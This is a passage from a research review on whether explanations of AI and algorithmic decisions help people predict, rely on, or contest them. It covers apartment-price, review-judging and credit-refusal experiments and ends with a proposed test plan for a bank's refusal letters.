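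Models' explanations of their own behaviour did little better. Without special training, the explanations did not help AI readers predict the edits. After training on CHIVE's findings, the explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, in which models' explanations of decisions about tables of data did help. A loan form resembles such a table more than the roofer's description does.

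### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output well don't necessarily make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly identical predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its formula.

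People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model also priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When the researchers added a note about the strange layout, the difference essentially disappeared.

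Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87%. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and tested 1,626 people.

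When judging beer reviews, people were 82% accurate on their own and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was reached 89%. Adding an explanation made no real difference, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations written by a person instead of software didn't help either. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and law school admission questions, but more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

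### Fluent reasons and misplaced trust

Language models bring a new difficulty because they can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. When the assistant explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

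*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied a setting in which people couldn't check the answer. Its participants, 25 in each group, had finished high school and were given problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
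|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. People shown an argument for the answer accepted slightly more wrong answers than people shown no explanation. Those shown the full reasoning text accepted about as many wrong answers, and their acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest in the group without any explanation. With about 200 judgements per group, the margin of error for the overall scores is around 10 points, so none of these groups clearly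 beat the one without an explanation. Giving arguments on both sides is promising because it was the only format that noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but the bank should test it on more people before relying on it.

Two other studies suggest that people read reasoning texts poorly. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning contained an error.

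Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence. Its 26 users said they trusted the AI less, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

### Spotting a wrong refusal

A refused applicant has a different task from an officer. She has to recognise that the decision is wrong and then get the bank to change it. The largest relevant experiment comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they were five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge each decision. They paid people for correct judgements and compared four explanations:

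- a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the averages for past applicants
- a list of only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction
- a combination of the two, covering the factors used
- the same combination with the exact decision rule

| Percentage who judged correctly | All data | Factors used | Combination | With exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
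| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a very high income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| *Felt confident about challenging errors* | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Almost everyone noticed when the algorithm had used wrong data about them. But people who learned how it worked felt more confident, yet challenged bad reasoning less often than those who saw only the list of data. Both groups accepted the correct refusal equally often, so those who saw only the list weren't challenging everything. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense.

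This is a concern for the bank, because its better letter to the designer lists the exact points. She might check that 24 + 20 − 10 equals 34 and give up, when she should question the rating behind the 24. The letter does point her to that rating and gives its error rate for self-employed people, but only a test can show whether that is enough to make her question it.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four explanations was better than none. It also didn't require participants to write a successful complaint. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who knows that the lender blames her short credit history and high debts, but can't get the evidence she would need to challenge this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that contesting a decision depends on legal protections, and that when an officer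 makes the final decision, the applicant needs to know how the officer used the model's recommendation.

There are at least three things to measure: whether people understand the model, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they can overturn a wrong decision. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the explanation with the exact rule did 18 points better at identifying which factor mattered most than those who saw only the list of data, but they were worse at spotting bad reasoning. European law gives people an explanation largely so that they can challenge the decision, and a bank that tests only whether its letters are clear won't find out whether they help people do that.

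### Advice that leads to a second refusal

Some applicants want advice on how to qualify next time rather than a way to contest the refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* explains that such advice assumes the refusal was right, which is what someone contesting it disputes. The bank can test its advice without readers by making the suggested change and running the system again.

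*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) applied a more lenient check to 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote about refusals under fixed rules, including American rules on food aid, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if any change to the facts it cited would have reversed the refusal. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would reduce them, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

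Checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't catch this problem. When several separate reasons applied, explanations that gave true reasons were no more likely than others to lead to approval. AI judges asked whether the reasons were correct gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, but the best judge did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

The simplest remedy was to tell the model to name every rule behind the refusal. This improved results by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 downloadable models that had much room to improve. The strongest models did well without this instruction, but still failed fairly often when four or more reasons applied. These figures overstate how useful the explanations were, because an explanation could pass without identifying which change would work. When 13 of the models wrote to the applicant directly, the exact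 changes they proposed led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Arunkumar V used no human readers, so the study doesn't show what real applicants would do with the advice.

### When explanations help

Explanations helped most when they let people check something quickly. In the FCA's experiment, people could compare the algorithm's data with their own and nearly always found the error. Theta's sources let people look up the answer. An officer can likewise check the explanation "no winter contract" against the documents in the roofer's file in a minute, but she can't check "the overall picture suggests instability".

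Pointing out what is unusual also helps, as with the note about the three bathrooms. In another of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Palod and colleagues found that reasoning texts and summaries seemed to help most when people were familiar with a problem, and arguments for and against when they weren't. *Trust Me on This* (2026), however, found that some people who felt sure of a topic ignored the explanations altogether.

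### Why a result may not carry over

Results differ between tasks even within one experiment, as Bansal and colleagues found with beer and book reviews. The same style of explanation could help an experienced loan officer, who can often tell when an income rating is wrong, but mislead a recruiter who is hiring outside her field. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people judging tutors' responses with an AI's help mostly did worse than the AI alone, which scored 80%, but it lists as a limitation that it studied only one type of decision. Sun argues that no single form of explanation, or way of measuring it, is enough for every task.

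The share of wrong answers can also change the result. Suppose an explanation makes officers accept 5 percentage points more of the right ratings and 5 points more of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 ratings are wrong, as in Palod and colleagues' study, the officers make 25 more good decisions and 25 more bad ones. If 8% are wrong, they make 46 more good decisions and four more bad ones. The explanation now looks helpful, although it still makes officers 5 points more likely to accept a wrong rating.

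### A test before the letters go out

In the UK, the FCA's rules already require firms to test their communications with customers where appropriate. The bank could test its refusal letters like this:

1. **Choose the cases.** Take 40 old refusals and remove anything that identifies the applicants. Have officers reassess them without seeing the model's rating, and pick the cases so that 20 refusals were right and 20 wrong. The wrong ones should include both false data and ratings that were too low.
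2. **Try out the advice.** Make each change that the letter suggests, and nothing else, and run the system again. If the change is to free text, run it 100 times. Rewrite any letter whose advice would usually lead to another refusal.
3. **Find suitable readers.** Recruit people who resemble the bank's applicants, including self-employed people and people who find official letters hard to read. Randomly give each person one case and one of three letters: the current one, the new one, or a bare refusal that says how to complain.
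4. **Ask for decisions.** Ask what the system would do if a certain detail changed, what the reader would do next, and whether she would challenge the refusal and on what grounds. Then give the challenges to officers who don't know which letter each reader saw, and count how many wrong refusals they reverse.
5. **Set the standard in advance.** With 800 readers per letter, half of them judging wrong refusals, the margin of error for those refusals is about 7 points, or somewhat more because many readers share a case. The bank could require the new letter to get at least 10 points more wrong refusals reversed than the bare one, without a large rise in challenges to correct refusals. It shouldn't count readers' confidence as a success.
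6. **Keep checking.** Repeat the test when the model, the points table or the letter changes. Every few months, have officers reassess a random sample of refused applicants who didn't complain, since the complaints file won't contain anyone whom a convincing letter talked out of a good case.
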